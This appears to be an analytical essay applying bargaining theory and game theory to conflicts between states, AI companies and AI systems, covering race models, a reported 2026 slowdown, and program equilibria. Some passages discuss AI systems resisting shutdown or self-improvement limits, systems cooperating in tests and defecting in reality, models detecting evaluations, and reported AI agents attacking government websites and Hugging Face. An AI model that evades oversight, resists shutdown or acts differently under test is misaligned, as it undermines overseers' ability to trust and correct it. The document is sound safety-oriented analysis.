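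Historical evidence suggests that broken promises matter at least as much as hidden strength. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Powell also observes that hidden strength does not explain long wars well, because each side knows the other well after a few years of fighting. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

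Goldstein expects power shifts to be a serious problem between people and AI systems, since the systems will keep improving and people will not. The problem is less direct between two AI systems, because both may improve. If each becomes ten times as capable, their relative capability does not change. It does change if one starts to accelerate before the other. In the earlier example of a 4-month lag, faster doubling turned a twofold gap in capability into a 16-fold one. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its capability, the weaker side's chance falls from 33 to 6 per cent.

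Whether the laggard would attack depends on how much it values the future. If the later period is worth 1, as before, war now is worth about 0.57 to the laggard, and the leader can easily use the first prize to persuade it not to attack. If the later period is instead worth 9, because it includes everything that happens afterwards, war is worth about 3.2 to the laggard and peace is worth at most 1.4. If an AI system planned centuries ahead, a rival would struggle to offer it enough this year to prevent an attack.

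Sudden jumps in ability make bargaining harder than steady growth does, because rivals have less time to adjust the terms. Goldstein cites evidence that some abilities appear abruptly as developers train larger models. Other researchers have argued that many of these jumps come from tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. But attacks in war also often fail if a single step goes wrong. If an attack has 20 steps and a system completes each one with 90 per cent reliability, the attack works 12 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent reliability, it works 67 per cent of the time, so a modest improvement in skill can greatly change who would win.

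A sudden jump in one side's power cannot cause a preventive attack if nobody expects it. Even an expected jump may not cause one if neither side knows who will make it. Suppose two equal rivals each think they have an even chance of being the one that pulls far ahead. Peace gives each half the prize now and an even chance of all of it later, for a total value of 1.0. If war now is worth 0.9, both are better off keeping the peace. The danger is greatest when a side that is ahead can see that it is about to be overtaken.

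Some bargains themselves shift the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are whether people should let AI systems improve themselves and whether people should be able to switch them off. A concession on either point weakens the side that makes it in the next negotiation. Between two AI systems, the obvious example is chips. A system that gives up a tenth of its chips to keep the peace will find the next demand harder to refuse. But a rising system could also prevent a war by handing over enough chips to slow its own rise. Fearon describes something similar among European powers, which sometimes compensated one another for gains in territory.

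A rising power may also have no wish to exploit its strength, but it has to convince others of this. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and knows whether it would respect its rival's sovereignty. The rival must decide whether to attack first without knowing this. If being dominated would mean a loss of 100 for the rival, and a war that prevented it would mean a loss of 30, the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30 per cent. A restrained state can't reassure its rival just by declaring good intentions, because an aggressive state would declare them too.

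For states, all this depends on what leaders believe about AI. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss a decisive advantage as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely but could lead them to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, worries about the opposite mistake, in which a state attacks because it wrongly fears being disarmed.

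Companies in the same country have much less to fear from power shifts, because a court will enforce their contracts no matter how much one of them has grown.

### Whether a war would have limits

Rivals who fail to avoid a war can still limit it. The United States and China fought each other in the Korean War but largely confined the fighting to Korea. Goldstein treats such restraint as another stag hunt, in which both sides prefer a limited war but each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

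The two sides also need to expect the same limit. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they find one in features that stand out to everybody, which he called focal points. An army can stop at a coastline, a river or a border and expect the enemy to understand, but it can't expect the same of an arbitrary line through the middle of an island. The difference between nuclear and ordinary explosives is also a focal point.

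Goldstein fears that people and AI systems would lack such limits. Enemies spare each other's cities partly because each has cities to lose, but AI systems may have no cities, territory or civilians. Their data centres may also be inside human cities, so people could not attack them without killing other people. Distance weakens an army as it moves away from home, but it gives little protection against software.

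His argument about asymmetry is the one that applies least to a war between two AI systems. Both would have data centres, power supplies and stored copies, so if one deleted the other's backups, the other could do the same. But they would lack precedent. Both might prefer a rule against destroying backups, but nobody has fought a war under that rule, so neither could be sure that the other would follow it. They could agree on limits in advance or borrow some from the human laws of war.

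Software attacks are also hard to keep within limits. In 2017 malware that Western governments blamed on Russia spread from Ukraine around the world and disrupted the Danish shipping company Maersk, which had no part in the conflict. An AI system that attacked one rival might hit several others that used the same software, and they might not believe it was an accident. States armed with AI would still have borders and cities, so they could still observe the familiar limits, at least outside cyberspace.

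### How capable systems might avoid war

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series with Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, explains how capable AI systems could avoid the two causes of war in Fearon's model. They could avoid wars over hidden strength if they could prove what they knew about themselves, and wars over broken promises if they could bind themselves to a deal. Whether they could do this by reading each other's code is a separate technical question.

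If systems could prove their strength, many would want to. Among ten systems of different strengths, the strongest gains by proving its strength, because rivals will then concede more. Everyone now knows that the systems that haven't done so are weaker, so the next strongest gains by proving its own strength, and so on. This fails if the proof would expose a vulnerability, for example by revealing the flaws a system plans to exploit. Clifton suggests that two systems could then copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other and report back only what the systems need to reach a deal.

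He gives three reasons why capable systems might fight anyway. Early systems may be able to start a destructive war before they can do anything so sophisticated. Building a more transparent successor may take time a system in a close race cannot spare. And some systems may be so complex that nobody can verify what they would do without enormous amounts of computing. Two of these problems might disappear as AI improves, but by then a war may already have happened. Partial improvement could even do harm, since systems that are better at committing themselves can also make more threats.

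Clifton's earlier research agenda describes a way to settle a dispute with a simulated war. Two countries want the same territory, and both trust a simulator in which one of them wins, say, 60 per cent of runs. They agree to give the territory to whoever wins a single random run. On average, this agreement is worth 0.6 to one country and 0.4 to the other, while war would be worth 0.5 and 0.3 with the costs used above. If they can divide the territory, splitting it 60 to 40 would be better, because the loser of a single run might fight rather than give up everything.

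The simulator needs accurate information about both sides, but each side has reason to exaggerate its strength to the simulator, just as it would to its rival. So a simulator helps most if it can examine both sides directly and keep what it learns secret.

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Mueller, thinks the arrival of artificial general intelligence could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. The most dangerous time, in her view, may be a long period before then, when states are unsure what their rivals can do. Better forecasts would probably prevent some wars that start because rivals disagree about who is stronger. They would not prevent wars that start because one side can't trust the other to keep its promises, and they might cause some, because a declining side would see its decline coming sooner. Learning more about a rival is also not always reassuring. In Powell's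 account, Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

Larger gains from peace help more dependably. In the earlier example, the rivals disagreed about A's chance of winning, so A expected 0.7 from war and B expected 0.4. A deal had to give them at least 1.1 in total, but there was only 1 to divide. If peace made the prize grow to 1.5, there would be enough for both, even if they still disagreed. AI might well produce gains of that size. But this works only if the growth requires both sides to survive. If the winner of a war could produce the same growth alone, the rivals would only be fighting over a larger prize.

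Rivals may also fight when keeping the peace would use up more than a war would destroy. Suppose two rivals share a prize worth 1 a year, and each must use resources worth 0.2 a year to guard against the other. Over ten years, an equal division is worth 3 to each. If a war would destroy the first year's prize but leave the winner with the whole prize for the other nine years and nobody to guard against, an even chance of winning is worth 4.5. Powell noted that states may fight for this reason, and AI systems that had to search constantly for each other's hidden copies might be in the same position.

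### Fairness and spite

Even when there are many deals that both rivals would prefer to fighting, they still have to agree on one. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that superintelligent systems could fail to agree if different developers had built them with different ideas of fairness. One system might insist on an equal division and another on the division with the largest total benefit. Each might refuse any deal that fell short of its standard so that others could not exploit it.

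People disagree about fairness too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Torges cites research in which average offers from Western students were typically 42 to 48 per cent, while those in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. These results are only an analogy for AI systems, which might agree more than those societies did if they learned from the same human writing. If they disagreed, they would struggle to negotiate a common rule of fairness, because every rule would favour one of them. Torges thinks developers are in a better position to choose a rule now, while nobody knows whose system it will favour.

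The model also assumes that neither side enjoys hurting the other. Suppose A values 2 points of harm to B as much as 1 point of gain for itself. In the original example, A's minimum demand rises from 0.5 to about 0.57, because B's losses in a war partly make up for A's own. If A values harming B as much as helping itself, it demands 0.6, and if B feels the same way, no possible deal would leave both sides better off than war.

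Clifton describes how training could unintentionally produce a spiteful system. If developers keep whichever system scores highest relative to its opponents, a system can succeed by lowering the opponents' scores instead of raising its own. He considers pure spite unlikely, but milder forms seem easier to produce by accident, and they would make every other cause of war worse.

A similar problem arises when whoever decides on war bears none of its costs. If A's leaders were in this position, they would demand at least 0.6 instead of 0.5. Dictators often are. An AI system might be too, if it ran safely on distant computers while the people it worked for suffered.

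### Mistakes at machine speed

Wars can also start because somebody misreads what is happening. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI could enable deception on a broad scale, including by third parties. A group that wanted two rivals to fight could fake an attack by one on the other, and the victim might have very little time to find out who was responsible.

Goldstein adds that AI systems may decide so fast that people have to hurry too, and that hurried decisions contain more errors. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to judge a warning of incoming American missiles, and he correctly reported a false alarm. An AI system could do a great deal of thinking in one second, but the evidence that would expose a false alarm, such as radar showing no missiles, may still take several minutes to arrive.

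Two fast systems could also push each other into a war that neither wanted. Suppose each answers every attack with one 20 per cent larger. After 40 replies, the attacks would be nearly 1,500 times as large as the first. Governments that took a day over each reply would have more than a month to stop. AI systems that replied within a second would reach that point within 40 seconds, although they could use the same speed to negotiate.

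Financial markets have already had this kind of problem. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push the price of a major American stock-index future down by about 5 per cent in less than five minutes. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Rival AI systems would have no exchange to impose a pause. They would have to agree on one beforehand, and each would have to trust the others not to attack during it.

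## Arms races and competition that stops short of war

Rivals can do great harm without attacking each other. Suppose two companies each want six more months to test a powerful AI system, but each releases its own now because it expects the other to. One of the systems could then cause a catastrophe, even though both companies would have preferred to wait.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

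*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of this kind among *n* teams. Each team is randomly assigned an ability *c* between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

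Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how able it or its rivals are, so they all choose the same *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε* ÷ *μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the cut gains it *εse* ÷ *μ*. But the team already had a one-in-*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, which costs it *ε* ÷ *n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

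*s* = *μ* ÷ (*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. If *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams settle on a safety level of 0.4 and run a 60 per cent risk of disaster. Each of the five is unlikely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

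| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, as one would expect, but knowledge, more surprisingly, makes it more dangerous. Suppose enmity, *e*, is 0.5 and everybody knows that the leader's ability is 0.3 above the runner-up's. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.6. To draw level, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.3. Winning would then be worth 0.3 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5). If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would try to overtake it. The leader therefore accepts a 40 per cent risk of disaster even though everybody knows it is ahead. It can take every precaution only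 if its lead is at least 0.5.

Adding teams can lower the risk. When each team knows only its own ability and *μ* is large, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With *μ* at 4 and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

None of this is a good argument for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements. Their model also has a single finish line, whereas real companies release new systems every few months, so a company may have a minor accident first and become more careful before a major one happens.

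### When the laggard gambles

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe asked in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) when a state would use a dangerous technology before learning how to make it safe. They found that a state that is behind in the race waits if it is only moderately hostile to the leading state or has little chance of winning, but takes the risk if it is very hostile and not far behind.

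Suppose a state will lose a race unless it uses an unfinished military AI system. Using the system gives it a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 60 per cent chance of losing and a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would do it 100 units of harm. If the harm from losing is 60, the average harm from gambling is 0.1 × 100 + 0.6 × 60, or 46, so the state gambles. If the harm from losing is only 20, the average harm from gambling is 22, and the state does better to accept defeat. It should also accept defeat if the harm from losing is 60 but the gamble has only a 5 per cent chance of winning and the same risk of disaster, because the average harm is then 61. If the state caught up and had an even chance of winning with a safe system, the average harm from waiting would be only 30, and it would have no reason to gamble.

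If the leader in a race expects its rival to gamble, it has a reason to hurry too, because winning quickly would end the race before the rival caused a disaster. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes a more extreme case, in which a military or terrorist group building AI deploys it in a desperate attempt to overthrow its competitors.

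In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Volunteers in a game risk much less than a government does, but the result fits the theory.

Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster. In the example where the harm from losing is 20, the state does not gamble while the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. If researchers reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the average harm from gambling falls to 18, so the state gambles and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 5 per cent. This can happen only if rivals are holding back because the technology is dangerous. If they are already using it, making it safer reduces the risk.

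*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for a race among three AI companies, each of which decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts about AI.

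The companies in Gan's model race because each bears only part of the danger it creates and because each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize. The prize accounts for about 65 per cent of the extra risk in the main case, but only 44 per cent if the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. If all the companies published every discovery immediately, they would slow down to the safer pace, because none could get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding, because learning that a rival is ahead is very different from getting everything the rival has discovered. But companies are unlikely to publish everything, and foreign rivals could read whatever they did publish.

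### Racing between states

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States and China would face three dangers if they raced to build superintelligence, the first of which is losing. At most one of them can win, and it may not be the United States.

A race could also lead to war, by tempting states into preventive attacks or by encouraging a weaker state to let AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

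The third risk is that humanity loses control of AI altogether. A race would leave less time for safety research, take people and money away from it, and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. The least careful developer might then decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But the number of projects matters less if only a few can afford enough chips.

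Aschenbrenner sees the same danger but draws the opposite conclusion, that the United States should compete hard because a country with a large lead can use part of it to work on safety. With a lead of 12 months rather than 1, it could stop for 6 months to make its AI safer and still finish first. On this view, slowing down early would only help less careful rivals. He also expects the United States to be able to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

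The arithmetic is right, but racing may not produce the lead, because China may speed up in response and leave the gap unchanged. Rendall and colleagues add that the leading country must also want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. For the strategy to work, China would also have to accept American terms or lose a confrontation without doing the United States more harm than it could bear. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator come to power in the United States.

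*Against racing to AGI* describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, and rejects it. One reason to reject it is that the winner may lose control of its own AI. Suppose a state values winning and keeping control at 100, mutual restraint at 60, a rival's victory at 20, and a loss of control by anyone at 0. If both states race, each has an even chance of winning, but the haste makes a loss of control more likely. The state's average payoffs are then:

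| Chance that the winner loses control | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 10% if one races, 20% if both do | Hold back 60, race 90 | Hold back 18, race 48 |
| 50% if one races, 70% if both do | Hold back 60, race 50 | Hold back 10, race 18 |
| 50% if one races, 90% if both do | Hold back 60, race 50 | Hold back 10, race 6 |

Only the first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Given the risks in the second row, each state wants to hold back if the other does, as in the stag hunt, so the states need trust more than punishment. Given the risks in the third row, a state does better to hold back even if its rival races.

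Two governments that agreed on everything else could therefore disagree about racing because they estimated the chance of losing control differently. They might also disagree about how bad a rival's victory would be. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. If a state values a rival's victory at 0 instead of 20, then even in the third row, when its rival races, it gets 5 by racing and 0 by holding back.

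It is also unclear whether China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to get there before the United States. They also do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. China's public statements are weak evidence, because a government racing in secret would not say so. If China is not racing, it could have a reason to start if the United States races.

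### The slowdown of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the leading developers to racing drivers who had slowed down under a caution flag, although the developers had made no formal agreement.

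On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for more oversight of AI development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

The government did much less. President Trump said the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI. On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it has no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company still has as much to gain from going faster. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were still no new laws, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story.

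Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he announced Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He also wanted Congress to consider making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies could raise the limit as they proved their safeguards. OpenAI suggested measuring intelligence by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate this measure differently, which makes it hard to compare models from different companies.

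The calls for legislation fit the race models, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would want a law that slowed everybody down and would keep racing until it got one. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence against those models, because the company gave up time without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But six weeks is short compared with the gaps of several months that can separate developers, and Anthropic continued its smaller research projects. In Gan's model, when one company slows down to the safer pace, its rivals slow only part of the way.

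The delay may also have cost Anthropic little. UA.News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. It also cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, who thinks a slowdown suits the laboratories because each new model costs so much more than the last. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies could afford to follow the rules and small ones could not. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. These commercial interests make the delay a weak test of what a company would sacrifice for safety, though they do not show that the safety concerns are insincere.

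The companies had also had similar scares. UA.News says that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into government websites in the United States and Australia and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Such incidents could make every company raise its estimate of the danger at the same time, as if they had all moved from the first row of the table to the second. Each would then be willing to slow down if it expected the others to. A scare known to only one company would have had less effect, because its rivals would have had no new reason to slow down.

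Amodei said that no safety incident caused Anthropic's delay, so shared scares may not explain all of the restraint, though they probably explain why so many rivals called for it within a few months. The events of 2026 are therefore good evidence that AI companies do not always race as fast as they can, but they give little reason to think the companies would keep holding back if the fear faded or if one of them released a much better model while the others waited.

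A government could impose a common pace on its companies, but competitors that agree among themselves to slow down may be violating antitrust law. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Rivalry between states also affects how governments treat companies, since the Trump administration and other critics of regulation warn that regulating could let competitors gain ground. Most of the restraint in 2026 came from American companies, so it provides little evidence about whether the United States and China would slow down for each other.

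### Competition among AI systems

AI systems acting for themselves might compete indefinitely. Suppose some systems start with 1 per cent of the world's resources, reinvest everything they earn and grow by 10 per cent a year. The others spend part of their earnings on other things, such as art or looking after people, and grow by 5 per cent. After about 99 years, the systems that reinvest everything would own half of the world's resources without having attacked anyone. If AI systems could fit a year's growth into a month, this would take about 8 years.

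In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, without anyone having decided that humanity should farm.

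Digital minds could evolve much faster than farming spread, because people or AI systems could copy a successful one and modify the copies. Competition might favour minds that concentrate better, enjoy their work more or fear failure more, and their goals could change along with their skills. Assadi mentions Bostrom's extreme possibility that digital minds lose the capacity for conscious experience because it does not help them compete. AI systems that copied whatever worked might come to behave alike within a few years, whereas the process Waltz described took states centuries.

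Competition does not always have this effect. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks makes them less competitive, yet they survive. Inefficient practices can persist because people today are far richer than they need to be to survive, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate them all. He warns that competitive pressure could return if growth and invention eventually stopped.

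A system can also compete hard without changing its goals. One that wanted to build cathedrals could reinvest everything for 8 years and build them afterwards, if the competition had ended by then. Advanced AI might make this patience easier. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age or die, and that people might be able to reset a system whose goals have drifted.

In his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch, Krueger's co-author, described how an economy could stop serving people without any single system being to blame. Companies hand their management over to AI because they would otherwise lose business. These AI-run companies then trade more and more with each other, until people can no longer tell whether most of what the companies produce is useful to anybody. Eventually production uses up things people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water.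 Shutting down one company would not help much, because others would take over its business.

Somebody would probably notice before then. If each system served its owners' interests, it should warn them that they were about to run out of drinking water and help them negotiate limits with other companies. The story is most plausible if the systems pursue only their own company's growth, or if each company expects its competitors to ignore any limit. In the second case, even systems that understood the danger would keep producing until they could trust each other's promises to stop.

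## Commitments between AI systems that can read each other's code

A government can publish its laws and let inspectors into its bases, but it cannot show a rival how its leaders will decide next year. An AI system is software, so a rival could in principle read its code or run a copy to find out in advance whether it will keep a promise. This is the main reason to expect AI systems to make more credible commitments than states do.

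### A program that cooperates with its own copy

Game theorists study this possibility with *program games*, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's code and then chooses a move. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each side might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two players who meet only once and can't read each other's code would both defect.

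In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called such a stable pair a *program equilibrium*.

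Unlike tit for tat, Tennenholtz's program works in a single round, because it reads the other side's code to see what it will do and responds in the same move. This would matter most between AI systems when a single betrayal could leave one of them helpless.

The program is very fragile, however. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two companies that started with the same code would stop cooperating as soon as one installed an update.

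Looser comparisons can be easy to fool. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan 2026), Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described an early tournament in which many programs searched each other's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words but defected.

### Proving that the other side will cooperate

Mihaly Barasz and his colleagues described a sturdier program in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). It looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and it cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Comments and spacing no longer matter, because they do not affect what the other program does. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can trick this one into cooperating and then defect against it.

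Two such programs cooperate rather than getting stuck waiting for proofs about each other. Let P be the statement "this program cooperates with its copy".

1. If there is a proof of P, the program will find it and cooperate, so P will be true.
2. Step 1 follows from the program's code, so it is possible to prove step 1 itself.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.
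4. So there is a proof of P. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The third step is strange because "if P is provable, then P is true" has consequences even though it sounds obvious. A consistent proof system cannot prove this about every statement, because it could then prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only about statements that it can already prove.

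A search through all possible proofs might never end. The mathematician Andrew Critch showed that the programs still cooperate if each checks only proofs up to a certain length, such as a million characters, as long as the limit is high enough. The two programs can have different limits.

A small change to the design can reverse the result. A program that defects if it finds a proof that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates, sounds more trusting than the original, but two copies of it will defect against each other. The same four steps show this, because "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out what happens when the two designs meet with equal limits on their searches. The original program defects, and the new one cooperates and gets 0.

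Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell collected other surprises of this kind in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). Duclaux and colleagues have since refuted one of their examples, using software to check the proofs. Specialists can make mistakes even about programs a few lines long, so developers should not rely on intuition when they design AI systems to deal with one another.

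### Simulating the other side

A simpler approach is to simulate the other program and copy whatever it does, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Oesterheld (2018) solved this in *Robust program equilibrium* with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability *e*, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result.

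When two of these programs meet, each simulation may contain another, but the chain has a chance *e* of stopping at each program. If *e* is 0.05, the chain ends after 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates, the program simulating it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, with the simulation taking the place of the previous round.

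A rival that always defects gets 5 when the program cooperates outright, which happens with probability *e*, and 1 the rest of the time. On average it gets

5*e* + 1(1 − *e*) = 1 + 4*e*

A rival that cooperates gets 3, which is more than it would get from constant defection as long as *e* is below one half. If *e* is 0.05, constant defection earns only 1.2. A subtler rival could defect at random and hope that the simulation shows it cooperating. If *e* were 0.4, defecting one time in ten would earn slightly more than 3. Random defection no longer helps the rival once *e* is below one third, so a designer should choose a small *e* and accept longer simulations.

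Developers would not all have to choose the same method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that Oesterheld's program and several proof-based programs cooperate with each other. With suitable settings, this group includes a proof-based program that takes advantage of programs that cooperate with everybody. Tennenholtz's program, however, cooperates with none of the programs in this group.

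This method is harder to use in larger groups. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and each of those may simulate two more. If *e* is 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the tenth level would have more than 600. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, analyses a version in which the programs share a sequence of random numbers and so all stop at the same level. Without shared numbers, a player could cheat so rarely that the other two would seldom both catch it in their simulations. If both are needed to punish the cheating, it may go unpunished. Rivalry among five AI systems might therefore be much harder to settle in this way than rivalry between two.

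### Revealing secrets on conditions

All these programs deal with broken promises. War can also start because a country cannot prove its strength without making itself vulnerable. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) extends program games to cover this problem. In its example, two countries dispute a territory, and the first is unsure how strong the second is. The second has a weak point in one of two places, but the first does not know which. The first country would lose more from a surprise attack on the wrong place than it could gain from one on the right place, so it will not attack while it has to guess. But any inspectors measuring the second country's strength would also discover the weak point.

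Suppose the second country is in fact strong, with a 60 per cent chance of winning a war in which each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory's value. War is then worth 0.5 to it. If it let the inspectors in, it could get a settlement worth 0.6, but then lose 0.3 to a surprise attack. It therefore keeps its secret and fights. Both countries would prefer the settlement without the surprise attack, which would give them 0.6 and 0.4 instead of the 0.5 and 0.3 they get from war.

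*Conditional disclosure* makes that outcome possible. The strong country's program reveals its secrets only if the other program will accept the settlement and leave the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that parties with this ability can reach any feasible outcome that each expects to be at least as good as being punished by the others. These include every efficient one, where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. In their example, the ability to reveal secrets unconditionally would not be enough, because the strong country would choose not to use it.

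In practice, a rival that can read a system's code may also be able to read the secrets in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code that makes decisions separate from the private information. They also develop Clifton's earlier idea of letting copies of the two systems inspect each other. The copies would run inside a sealed computer, which would erase its contents if either copy tried to send out something that the other side had not agreed to reveal. They present all this as an ideal to work towards, since no current AI system is transparent enough.

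### Whether the code can be trusted

Current AI systems are neural networks, which are very unlike the short programs in these proofs. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* warns that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large network will do. Oesterheld and Filan both think of the proofs as stand-ins for good but uncertain beliefs about another system. Filan does not know whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

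Simulation seems more promising, because nobody has to understand a network to run it. But a system that could recognise a simulation might cooperate there and then defect in reality. As Duclaux and colleagues observe, testing deters bad behaviour only if the system cannot tell the tests from real situations. AI developers already face this problem, because some models can detect when they are being tested.

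A party must also show that the code it hands over is the code it runs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each side can change what its program does without the other noticing, the stable outcomes are the same as if neither could read the other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both sides defect.

The check does not have to be perfect. Suppose it exposes a swapped program with probability *q*, and the other side then defects. Cheating is worth 1 × *q* + 5(1 − *q*), which is no better than cooperating if *q* is at least one half. But the check has to be more reliable when a successful betrayal would gain more. If betrayal would eliminate the rival for good and so be worth 100 instead of 5, the check has to catch about 98 per cent of cheats. Hardware that reports which program it is running might help, though each side would then have to trust whoever made the chips.

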